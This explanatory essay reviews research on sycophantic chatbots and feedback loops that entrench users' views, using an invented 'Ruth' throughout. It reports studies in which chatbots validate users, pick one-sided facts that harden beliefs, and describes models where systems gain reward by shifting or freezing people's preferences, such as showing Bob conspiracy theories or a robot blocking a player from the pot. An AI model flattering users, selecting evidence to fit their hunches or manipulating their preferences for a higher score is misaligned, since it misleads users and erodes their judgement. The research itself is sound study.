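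Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, compared with a control group, the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and more certain by 4.04. Someone who supported gun control at 70 on a 100-point scale would move to about 73. The challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. Affirmation seems to have hardened political views slightly, but a short conversation with a challenging chatbot could soften them by about as much.

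The chatbot without special instructions didn't significantly increase extremity. So these results show what a chatbot can do when told to validate people, but are weaker evidence about how ordinary chatbots affect political views. The work is also less settled than Cheng and colleagues' paper, because it was still a preprint and hadn't been peer reviewed as of January 2026, according to Hedrih.

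The third experiment tested which part of sycophancy was responsible. Some of the chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up more extreme than people who talked to a disagreeable one only when the chatbots gave facts. The selection of facts explained why people's attitudes changed, though they enjoyed the conversations because of the validation.

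This makes the participants look fairly reasonable, since their views shifted when they heard facts but not when they heard only praise or disagreement. Their mistake was to trust the sycophantic chatbots' selection of facts. They saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they had little reason to wonder what the sycophantic ones had left out.

### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

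All these experiments measured people just after a single conversation or reply. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report five studies with 3,075 Americans, including one study that lasted three weeks. They also built a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues lacked. Because language models tend to be sycophantic by default, they used a second step to remove validating language from its replies. All the chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o.

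The first study asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with an AI. They valued emotional support more from someone close to them than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations, and recognition of their strengths by 0.64. They valued practical advice about equally from both. When 391 other people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, they rated the sycophantic version higher for the two kinds of support that the first group had valued more from people: emotional support, by 0.54 standard deviations, and recognition, by 0.73. They didn't rate its practical advice significantly higher.

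In a third study, 592 people reported what they expected from a later conversation with a friend, partner or relative about the same problem. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). These differences are small, but they matter here because friends can object to things a sycophantic chatbot would let pass.

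In the three-week study, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with chatbots had twelve conversations about topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering or had already done something unwise, so that uncritical support might do harm.

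By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Both groups spent about as much time with other people, so if those with the sycophantic chatbot were hearing fewer objections from friends, it wasn't because they had stopped seeing them.

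The signs of moral hardening were much weaker. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their perspective than people who used the challenging one, but no surer than people who used the neutral one. Their intellectual humility (roughly, their readiness to accept that they might be wrong) differed from the neutral group's by only 0.01 standard deviations. With about 340 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, but a true effect of 0.2 would be hard to reconcile with this result.

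People with the sycophantic chatbot also didn't rate themselves significantly higher compared with the average person. They were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above people they knew, but this may have been chance. In another experiment, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

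People might still act worse even if their moral judgements don't change. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people reported stronger intentions to act on it. Ruth could keep thinking both sisters were partly at fault and still not ring, because the chatbot told her to put herself first.

In the last study, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than other people to say that it gave the most useful advice.

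This need not conflict with the first study, in which people looked to humans more than to AI for emotional support, because the questions and participants were different. Ruth can think sympathy is worth more from a friend and still prefer the most sympathetic of three chatbots. A company that asked her only which chatbot she preferred would learn to give her sympathy, and might never find out that she would rather get it from a friend.

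### Why the results differ

| Study | Sycophantic chatbot compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical chatbot | Surer of being right and less willing to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | More extreme and more certain political views, and higher opinions of themselves |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | A neutral chatbot | No significant difference in certainty, humility or self-rating |
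| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | A neutral chatbot | No significant difference in blame or perspective-taking |

The choice of comparison explains much of the difference between Cheng and colleagues' results and Ibrahim and colleagues'. Both sets of results would follow if criticism makes people doubt themselves and affirmation has little effect. But the neutral chatbot may be a misleading baseline. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so two chatbots that both seem to approve might produce similar judgements. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did rate the sycophantic chatbot as more validating than the neutral one, which partly answers this worry.

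The outcomes also differ. Someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, for instance by deciding that neither of them did anything wrong. Timing may explain the disagreement about self-ratings, since a compliment can briefly make someone feel cleverer than average. Rathje and colleagues measured self-ratings around a single conversation, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared answers from before and after three weeks.

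Another possible explanation is that chatbots have much more information about politics than about their users' lives. A sycophantic chatbot can give Ruth facts about gun control that she hadn't heard, but when she discusses her sister, it has only what she has told it, so it can offer praise but little new evidence. If selected facts cause most of the hardening, we should expect more of it in politics than in private quarrels. Nobody has tested this directly, and the explanation would be less reassuring if chatbots could read their users' messages and calendars.

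### How agreement raises certainty without evidence

Why would selected facts make a sensible person too certain? Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, answer with a model of someone who reasons perfectly apart from one false assumption. She begins with some evidence, d₀, and forms a hypothesis. She tells a chatbot her hypothesis and it gives her a new piece of evidence, d₁. She then updates her belief in each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

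p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)

A sycophantic chatbot draws new evidence from the world as it would be if the user's hypothesis were true, instead of from the world as it is. The user doesn't know this, so she treats the evidence as a fair sample.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that long prison sentences reduce crime. She believes that a study would find an effect 70 per cent of the time if they do, and 30 per cent of the time if they don't. She tells the chatbot that she thinks they work, and it describes ten studies in the proportions she would expect if she were right, seven for and three against. Each study in favour multiplies her odds by 7/3, and each study against divides them by 7/3. With four more studies in favour than against, her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × (7/3)⁴, or about 44, and she is now 98 per cent sure. The conversation may have felt balanced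 to her because the chatbot included some opposing studies.

If she had voiced the opposite hunch, the proportions would have been reversed and she would have ended up about 5 per cent sure. The chatbot's selection reflected what she said, so it couldn't tell her whether she was right. Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If people voice each hypothesis as often as their starting evidence supports it, then on average

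E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Of a hundred people who start where Ruth did, about sixty would become nearly certain that long sentences work and forty nearly certain that they don't. Their average belief would still be about 60 per cent, so someone who looked only at the average would miss the change.

Ruth would also respond less to the next objection. Reading one opposing study before talking to the chatbot would have lowered her belief from 60 to 39 per cent, but reading it afterwards lowers it only from 98 to 95. She is still reasoning correctly from what she thinks she knows, though she looks stubborn to others. In this model, affirmation makes even someone with no wish to be right slower to revise their beliefs. A team led by Kartik Chandra at MIT also concluded that even a perfectly rational person can be misled by a sycophantic chatbot, according to United Nations University's *The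 echo chamber in your pocket*.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a number puzzle. A chatbot showed participants the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess its rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people in such experiments guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Participants saw two more sequences, and each time they guessed the rule and said how sure they were.

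| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1, behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. People did no worse with another version, which praised their thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule. This fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that selected evidence changes beliefs more than praise does. The large fall in confidence with random sequences is less certain than it looks, because 16 per cent of that group didn't give a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

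A number puzzle has a right answer that few people care about. Batista and Griffiths say they don't know whether the same thing happens with deeply held political and social beliefs, which may be harder to shift. The model could still apply to the factual beliefs behind moral attitudes, such as whether prison deters crime, and to people's accounts of their experiences. If Ruth thinks prisoners have an easy life and the chatbot tells her only about prisoners who live comfortably, she will become surer that conditions don't need to change.

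Even when the chatbot offers no facts, its agreement can count as evidence for Ruth if she takes it for an independent judge. How much it should count depends on how often the chatbot agrees with people whom most others think are in the wrong. Suppose Ruth starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that most people would side with her rather than her sister, and the chatbot agrees with 90 per cent of users whom most people would support. If it also agrees with 51 per cent of the rest, its agreement should raise her estimate to 64 per cent. If she believes it agrees with only 10 per cent of the rest, her estimate will rise to 90 per cent. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that its effects on judgement were stronger when people saw it as more objective.

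### If only approval counted

Suppose a company stopped using all measures of engagement, such as conversation length and return visits, and trained its chatbot only on what users say they like. Training would no longer push the chatbot to prolong conversations, so it could tell a user to ring her sister without being penalised if she then closed the app. Training would also no longer directly reward it for replacing her friends.

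Training a chatbot for approval instead of engagement could still push it to agree with users. The thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update, the quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and the choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' last study are all forms of approval, and each can favour answers that affirm the user. The agreement might also become harder to notice. People often recognise obvious flattery, but the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes research in which many participants found an AI more authentic when it subtly shifted its position towards theirs. A chatbot trained only on ratings could learn to do the same.

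Hardening is less certain to remain, because users' approval and their more extreme attitudes seem to have different causes. In Rathje and colleagues' experiment, people enjoyed the validation, but the one-sided facts changed their attitudes. A chatbot might therefore tell Ruth that it understands why crime frightens her, then give her a fair account of the evidence on prison sentences. She might like that as much as flattery. But if she sees unwelcome facts as a sign of bias, she will rate the answer lower, and training on her ratings will gradually remove such facts. Testing a chatbot that validates users but gives them balanced facts would help to settle this.

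The result also depends on whose approval counts, and when. Ruth's sister can't rate the chatbot's answers, although she has to live with the consequences. Ruth might approve of the answers less a month later if she and her sister are still not speaking. For this reason, some researchers want companies to aim for long-term satisfaction instead.

How much an approval-trained chatbot slows moral revision depends on whom Ruth would otherwise have asked. If she would have talked to a colleague who tells her when she is being unfair, the relevant comparison is with a critical chatbot, and the effect could be substantial. If she would have brooded alone, a neutral chatbot may be a better comparison, and the effect could be close to zero. Friends don't always criticise either. In Ibrahim and colleagues' first study, recognition of their strengths was one of the things people most wanted from those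 close to them, and presumably their friends often provide it. The person most likely to give Ruth a reason to change her mind is the sister she shouted at, but an affirming chatbot may leave Ruth feeling that she has already talked about it enough.

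## Can learning from stated preferences entrench a whole population's views?

The chatbots in the affirmation experiments influenced people but didn't learn from them. Outside the laboratory, companies retrain their models on what users say and prefer, so a model can influence millions of people and then learn from them. In theory, this loop can entrench a whole population's views even if nobody optimises for engagement, but the evidence that it is already doing so is weak.

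### How people count evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models a loop in which people honestly report what they believe, and an AI combines their reports and tells everyone the result. The model doesn't include clicks, viewing time or return visits. Qiu also led ProgressGym, which attributed the entrenchment of moral blind spots to preference learning.

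Suppose 100 people, including Ruth, want to know how harsh their country's prisons are on a scale from 0 to 100. In each round, each person learns something first-hand, perhaps from a visit or a letter. These observations are right on average, but each has a random error with variance σ². Precision is one divided by the variance, and it measures how confident Ruth should be in an estimate. After t rounds, the average of her own observations has a precision of t/σ².

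Ruth also has a combined belief, which takes account of what the AI tells her. Her confidence in it, and the AI's confidence in its own combined belief, are

Ruth's confidence = t/σ² + λ₂ × (the AI's confidence in the last round)

AI's confidence = t/σ² + λ₁ × (the sum of all 100 people's confidence in the last round)

Each combined estimate is an average of the estimates that went into it, weighted by confidence. The number λ₂ measures how much people trust the AI. At 0 they ignore it, and at 1 they trust its belief as much as their own. The weight the AI gives each person's belief is λ₁, which represents the strength of preference learning. The people don't talk to each other.

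Ruth treats the AI as an independent source, but some of what it tells her came from her own evidence, so she counts that evidence twice and becomes too confident. She reports her new confidence to the AI, which passes it on to the other 99 people, and they do the same. The AI makes the same kind of mistake when it treats people's reports as independent of what it told them. In Batista and Griffiths' model, a chatbot misled Ruth by choosing evidence to fit her hunch, but here the AI only repeats what people sincerely believe.

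### The threshold

If N is the number of people plus the AI, each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this number is above 1, recycled confidence compounds, while real evidence only accumulates at a steady rate. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With 100 people, N is 101. If both trust values are 0.1, the result is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly at the threshold. If both are 0.2, it is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4.

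| Both trust values | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Ruth's confidence after 20 rounds | Where combined beliefs end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | As if from 120 observations | At the truth |
| 0.2 | 4 | As if from about a million observations | At some other value |

By then the 100 people have made only 2,000 observations in total. When the trust values are 0.2, Ruth's own 20 observations carry about 0.002 per cent of the weight in her combined belief, not counting their indirect influence on her through the AI.

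In this model, each person's private average always approaches the truth, so even above the threshold, Ruth would eventually get the right answer if she relied only on her own experience. The published theorem uses the symbol for the private average, which would mean that people's own observations mislead them, but the proof in the appendix is about the combined belief.

In a larger population, trust values even lower than 0.2 would be enough for lock-in. However, Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

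The appendix extends the result to people who trust the AI to different degrees. Ten enthusiasts with trust values of 0.5 in both directions are enough to pass the threshold, since 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other ninety then get stuck too, as long as they trust the AI even slightly, because its confidence grows without limit and eventually outweighs all the evidence they have seen. Real people would probably stop taking the AI's confidence at face value long before then. Qiu and colleagues also mention forces that could weaken the loop, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

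### If there is no true value

The model is relevant even to anti-realists, although it defines lock-in as settling on a false belief, because the settling is more worrying than the falsehood. When both trust values are 0.2, the typical error in the final estimate is less than a tenth of the error in a single observation, because the estimate still averages the early observations of 100 people. A real population could do much worse if its members shared a bias, but then they would be wrong even without an AI.

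More importantly, people stop responding to new experience. Above the threshold, early observations count for more than later ones because they pass through the feedback loop more times. With trust values of 0.2, the first two rounds of observations carry three-quarters of the weight in the final estimate, no matter how long people keep observing.

Suppose conditions in the prisons change after round 20, and everything people see from then on supports a different number. At or below the threshold, combined beliefs would eventually move to that number. With trust values of 0.2, they would only ever move about a millionth of the way there. As with Risco and Lleonart-Anguix's model, an anti-realist can treat μ, the quantity people are estimating, as the attitude that their experiences would together support. On that reading, the loop has cut people's attitudes off from those experiences, which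 closely fits the definition of moral stasis.

This reading has two difficulties. Ruth and her sister might react differently to the same prison visit without either making a mistake, in which case there is no single μ for everyone. Learning from the AI would then pull both sisters towards an average that suits neither, even below the threshold. People can also respond to an objection by changing what they count as evidence. If Ruth decides she has been listening too much to prison governors and too little to prisoners, she may reinterpret everything she has heard. The model cannot represent this, so it may exaggerate how permanently people would be stuck.

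### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. Each simulated person started with a short opinion on one of four topics from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016
- whether population decline is good for future generations
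- whether Citizens United, the Supreme Court ruling on political spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she didn't retire after her second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and gave its own. The simulated people, whom the researchers had told to trust it to varying degrees, then updated theirs. Another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

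Opinions converged on all four topics. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two clusters with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. The other topics also ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the pattern held across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The instructions may explain some of this. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority was an expert, forbade them to say "it's a complex issue", and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. This makes it harder to settle on a moderate view. One model also simulated every person, so opinions may have converged partly because that model leans a certain way on each topic, regardless of what the group thinks.

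The simulated people also received no new evidence after the start, so only the authority's opinion could change their minds. In the mathematical model, lock-in happens even though new observations keep arriving. Qiu and colleagues say they want to test what happens when the simulated people receive new evidence too. Real people might also converge less. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of humans and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

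### What 167,062 users talked about

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real people in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. It covers 167,062 users and about 838,000 conversations over a year. They removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked mostly like automated use.

They then used language models to list the concepts that came up and to pick out the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with broad clusters at the top and specific concepts at the bottom. To measure diversity, they took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both:

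D = 1 − log(average of T/C) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the tree and C is the size of that smallest cluster. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 1 if two random concepts share only the tree itself, and 0.5 if they always share a cluster of 1,000.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. If simply talking to chatbots narrowed people's concerns, we would expect diversity to fall in both groups. Some specialised work may have moved from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

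The more direct test used the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Newer versions had presumably learned from more recent human data, so the feedback loop should strengthen at each switch. At all three switches the researchers could study, the slope of the trend in value-laden diversity decreased, though diversity may still have been rising, only more slowly. The result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch was fragile, and with one alternative measure the slope increased.

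A change in who was using the website could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant. The main measure, based on 181 people, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the declines occurred. Versions can differ in style, ability and what they refuse to discuss, and any of these differences could affect what people ask about.

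Even a clear decline in diversity would be weak evidence of moral stasis, because the researchers counted topics, not opinions. If Ruth asks why prison sentences are so short and her sister asks why they are so long, both have raised the concept of prison sentences. A population that discussed only prisons would score very low on diversity, even if half of it changed its mind every week. Moral stasis could also occur alongside a high score, if people discussed a thousand topics without ever changing their minds.

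WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a larger version of the collection with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat heavily over-represents expert users and contains a lot of automated use. Its mix of tasks also changed quickly between March 2023 and September 2024. Requests to write text rose from 23 to 55 per cent of conversations, while simple factual questions fell by about half. If people asking for stories and essays raise different moral topics from people looking things up, diversity could change without anyone's interests narrowing.

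Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little, and that most of the change in the population came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. They measured tasks and writing style, not moral topics, but their finding is a reason to give more weight to the results for individual users, which were the weakest part of the WildChat study.

The models in that study date from 2023 and early 2024, and companies have since changed both the models and how they train them. There seems to be no published replication on newer models. A related experiment raises doubts about one step in the loop, where the AI's influence on people changes what it later learns from them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), brief conversations with each of three commercial chatbots shifted people's reported values in the same direction, mostly towards self-enhancement,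 but the shift had faded by the next task. An AI that surveyed these people later would learn roughly what they had valued beforehand. But an AI that learned from their ratings during the conversation might treat the temporary values as lasting, and could then diverge from its users as their own views recovered.

### One large loop or many small ones

Personalisation might seem to solve the problem, since an assistant that learned only from Ruth couldn't spread her opinions to anyone else. Qiu and colleagues reply that this merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their model supports a weaker conclusion, because it is much harder for a small loop to pass the threshold. With one person and one AI, N − 1 is 1, so the condition for lock-in is

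λ₁λ₂ > 1

The trust values of 0.2 that were enough to lock in 100 people give a product of only 0.04. If the AI gives Ruth's beliefs the same weight as its own (λ₁ = 1), she has to trust it more than she trusts herself for lock-in to occur.

But personalisation probably changes the trust values too. An assistant that learns only from Ruth may follow her views far more closely than one that serves millions, and she may trust it more than a stranger's assistant because it knows her. If both values rose to 2, recycled confidence would compound as fast as in the group of 100. The final estimate would also be much worse, with a typical error roughly half that of a single observation, because it would depend mainly on the first few things Ruth and her assistant happened to learn.

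If everyone had such an assistant, people could get stuck on different moral views, which would be moral stasis without lock-in. This might be easier to escape than a collective loop, because people with different views could still argue with each other, which the model does not include. But researchers who look for lock-in by measuring diversity would miss this stasis, because a survey would show plenty of disagreement.

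Research on personalised chatbots supports parts of this account but hasn't tested the whole loop. *MemBubble* (2026) found that a chatbot's memory of a user can make its answers to open-ended requests less varied. But it used fixed conversation histories, so it couldn't show whether the user's next message would also become narrower. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that a chatbot which gradually adjusts its stance in response to a user's feedback could harden the user's existing beliefs.

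A smaller feedback loop can involve a group of people rather than a single user. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared one AI that learns from everybody with several local AIs that each learn about one topic from people with first-hand knowledge of it. In their model, people start with one observation each and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their neighbours and the AI. People learned more accurately on every topic with the local AIs than with no AI, but replacing the local AIs with a single global one made learning worse on at least one topic. A local AI for prisons would learn from prisoners and guards, an advantage that a personal assistant wouldn't have if it learned from Ruth, who has never been inside a prison.

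Acemoglu and colleagues judge the outcome by how close the final consensus is to the average of everyone's initial observations. This standard suits an anti-realist, who can see the average as giving everyone's experience equal influence. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, it should have two-thirds of the influence by this standard. When people mostly talk to their own side, the majority can have up to four-fifths even without an AI. A global AI that gives the majority more than four-fifths of the weight in training always makes the outcome worse, provided both groups rely on it equally. But giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably help, and can overcorrect if the groups are very mixed or very separate.

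### What engagement would change

The loop runs without engagement optimisation, but engagement optimisation could speed it up or slow it down. Nobody has measured how it affects each part of these models, so the table gives only the most plausible direction of each effect.

| Part of the loop | Likely effect of optimising engagement |
|---|---|
| People in one loop (N − 1) | More users, but smaller loops if the system personalises |
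| Weight on each person's beliefs (λ₁) | Lower for feeds, perhaps unchanged for chatbots |
| People's trust in the AI (λ₂) | Unclear |
| Private experience | Less of it, though the threshold stays the same |
| Speed of updating | Faster |

Feeds would probably give less weight to people's beliefs, because Ruth's taps on insults reveal little about her view of prisons. A feed may even show her things she disagrees with, as X's algorithm seems to have done for Democrats. Chatbots may differ, because an answer that agrees with Ruth can lead her both to rate it highly and to come back.

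Optimising a chatbot for engagement could raise or lower people's trust in it. People who spend more time with it may come to rely on it, but they may also notice that it is designed to keep them using it. Companies that train on ratings have a more direct reason to make a chatbot seem trustworthy, since people tend to give higher ratings to answers they trust.

Time on an app can replace time spent visiting a prison or talking to someone who has been in one. In Qiu and colleagues' model, fewer observations in each round make the estimate that people settle on less accurate but don't change the threshold. Engagement data also arrives faster than survey answers, so a company could update its system more often. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a global AI that updates slowly enough can reliably improve learning across the range of segregated societies they consider, but one that updates too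 quickly can't, however its designers weight the two groups.

A company that replaced clicks with surveys might therefore slow the loop by updating the AI less often, but strengthen it by learning more directly what people believe. The company could weaken the loop more reliably by recording what people think before they consult the AI and giving those answers more weight in training, so that the AI feeds less of people's own evidence back to them.

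## When does an optimiser gain by keeping preferences as they are?

In a model where 100 people and an AI recycle each other's evidence, everyone's views get stuck, but nobody gains from it, and the AI has no score that would fall if people changed their minds. Other systems do score higher when attitudes stay the same, and training them harder makes them better at preventing change. Whether a system gains from stasis depends on which attitude scores higher and how far into the future the score is measured. Optimising for either satisfaction or engagement can reward stasis or change.

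### Stasis as a by-product

People can get stuck in habits that no system gains from. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined about 140,000 conversations from about 8,000 chatbot users and found that their habits of using the chatbot were surprisingly "sticky" and shaped by what they happened to try early on. These habits were not moral attitudes. Systems can also influence people without gaining from it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when those are random.

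Neglect can have a similar effect. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can change a great deal over months, while most training methods and metrics for language models assume that preferences are fixed. Suppose Ruth tells an assistant in January that prison policy bores her. In March her cousin goes to prison and she starts to care, but in June the assistant is still leaving prisons out of her news. The assistant would satisfy her better if it noticed the change, so its maker has a reason to fix the problem. *HorizonBench* (2026) offers a way to test for this by simulating users whose life events each change two to five related preferences, as when a new career alters someone's commute and financial priorities.

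Better measurement can end this sort of stasis. But if stasis raises the system's score, better measurement may make the stasis worse, because the system can identify more accurately which attitudes to protect.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first kind, because they don't want a system to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

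### Ruth over five months

In an invented example, Ruth starts with attitude A, that prison conditions don't matter much. For five months, a system either shelters her from objections to A or exposes her to them. If it shelters her, she keeps A throughout. If it exposes her, she switches after the first month to attitude B, that prison conditions matter a great deal. B makes her less satisfied because the news upsets her, but she reads more of it.

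| Score | Per month in A | Per month in B | Total if sheltered | Total if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.0 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.0 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.1 |
| Engagement, if B puts her off the news | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.9 |

A system that maximises satisfaction shelters Ruth, while one that maximises engagement exposes her. But if her new concern makes her avoid the news, sheltering her produces more engagement, so both systems shelter her.

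A system that looks only one month ahead is indifferent, since Ruth holds A in the first month either way. If a and b are the monthly scores in A and B, then over H months sheltering leads by

(H − 1)(a − b)

The lead in satisfaction is zero when the system looks one month ahead, and it grows by 0.4 with each further month. If b is larger than a, the same formula gives a negative number, and the advantage of exposure grows the further ahead the system looks.

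Ruth might also value being open to revision, whatever she ends up believing. Suppose this is worth w to her in each month that the system exposes her to objections. Exposure then scores 3.4 + 5w on satisfaction, which is more than 5.0 only if w is above 0.32. Over a longer period the threshold rises towards 0.4, because the first month, when exposure doesn't lower her satisfaction, becomes a smaller part of the total. She ticked the box for thoughtful posts from the other side, which suggests that w is above zero but doesn't show how large it is.

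The example assumes that objections always change Ruth's mind, though she might dismiss them, and that hearing them has no downside for her. It also assumes that B lasts. If B faded as quickly as the shifts in values in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the system would have to expose her to the objections repeatedly. The totals leave out the prisoners' satisfaction, and they would be the same if insults rather than reasons had moved her to B.

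There is also a less obvious assumption in the example, that each month should be judged by how satisfied Ruth is with the attitude she holds that month. The whole period could instead be judged by Ruth's view of it in January, or by her view of it in May.

### Whose judgement counts?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice mathematically. In the standard model of an AI making decisions, called a Markov decision process, the AI takes an action a in a state s of the world, the world moves to a new state, and the AI collects a reward. The rule that sets the reward never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state θ, which covers everything about a person that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the world and the person,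 with probability

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

Each cognitive state has its own reward rule, so a person can welcome an action in one state and hate the same action in another. The model doesn't specify which of these judgements the AI should follow.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. His two selves judge these actions as follows.

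| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI's score adds up Bob's judgement of each action at the time it happens. If he starts as his ordinary self, five rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, while doing nothing scores 50, so the AI scores higher by turning him into a believer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time use something like this "real-time" objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

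The same objective produces stasis if Bob starts out believing the conspiracy theories. He would recover if the AI left him alone, but that scores only −100 + 4 × 10 = −60, while showing him five more rounds of them scores 500. An engagement-maximising system could therefore change one person's mind and keep another from changing his.

An AI that serves Bob's initial preferences gains nothing from making him easier to please. This protects him if he starts as his ordinary self. But if he starts as a believer, the AI scores best by keeping him one, and if he recovered, it would score best by pushing him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again later what he wants might not help, because he would still be a believer and would ask for more of the same.

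They compare eight objectives in all.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards moving people to attitudes that score well, and keeping them there |
| Final | The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves people approving |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Lock-in, and sometimes lasting unhappiness |
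| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she develops | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and still rewards quick influence |
| Privileged | That of one state the designer picks | The designer has to justify the choice |
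| ParetoUD | That of every state the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Optimising the initial objective can also change people. Derek longs to be a poet but will dislike the life if his AI assistant motivates him to become one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him while he is miserable. The AI always judges its actions by Derek's initial preferences, but whether he stays the same depends on what those preferences favour.

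In another of their examples, an AI keeps someone away from an experience. A person and a robot make soup together in a video game. The person likes only delivering the soup, but would come to enjoy adding onions if she tried it. If the robot serves her initial preferences, it gains by blocking her way to the pot, even when adding an onion would help them both win. Similarly, a system could preserve Ruth's view of prisons, without defending it, by making sure she never reads a prisoner's letter.

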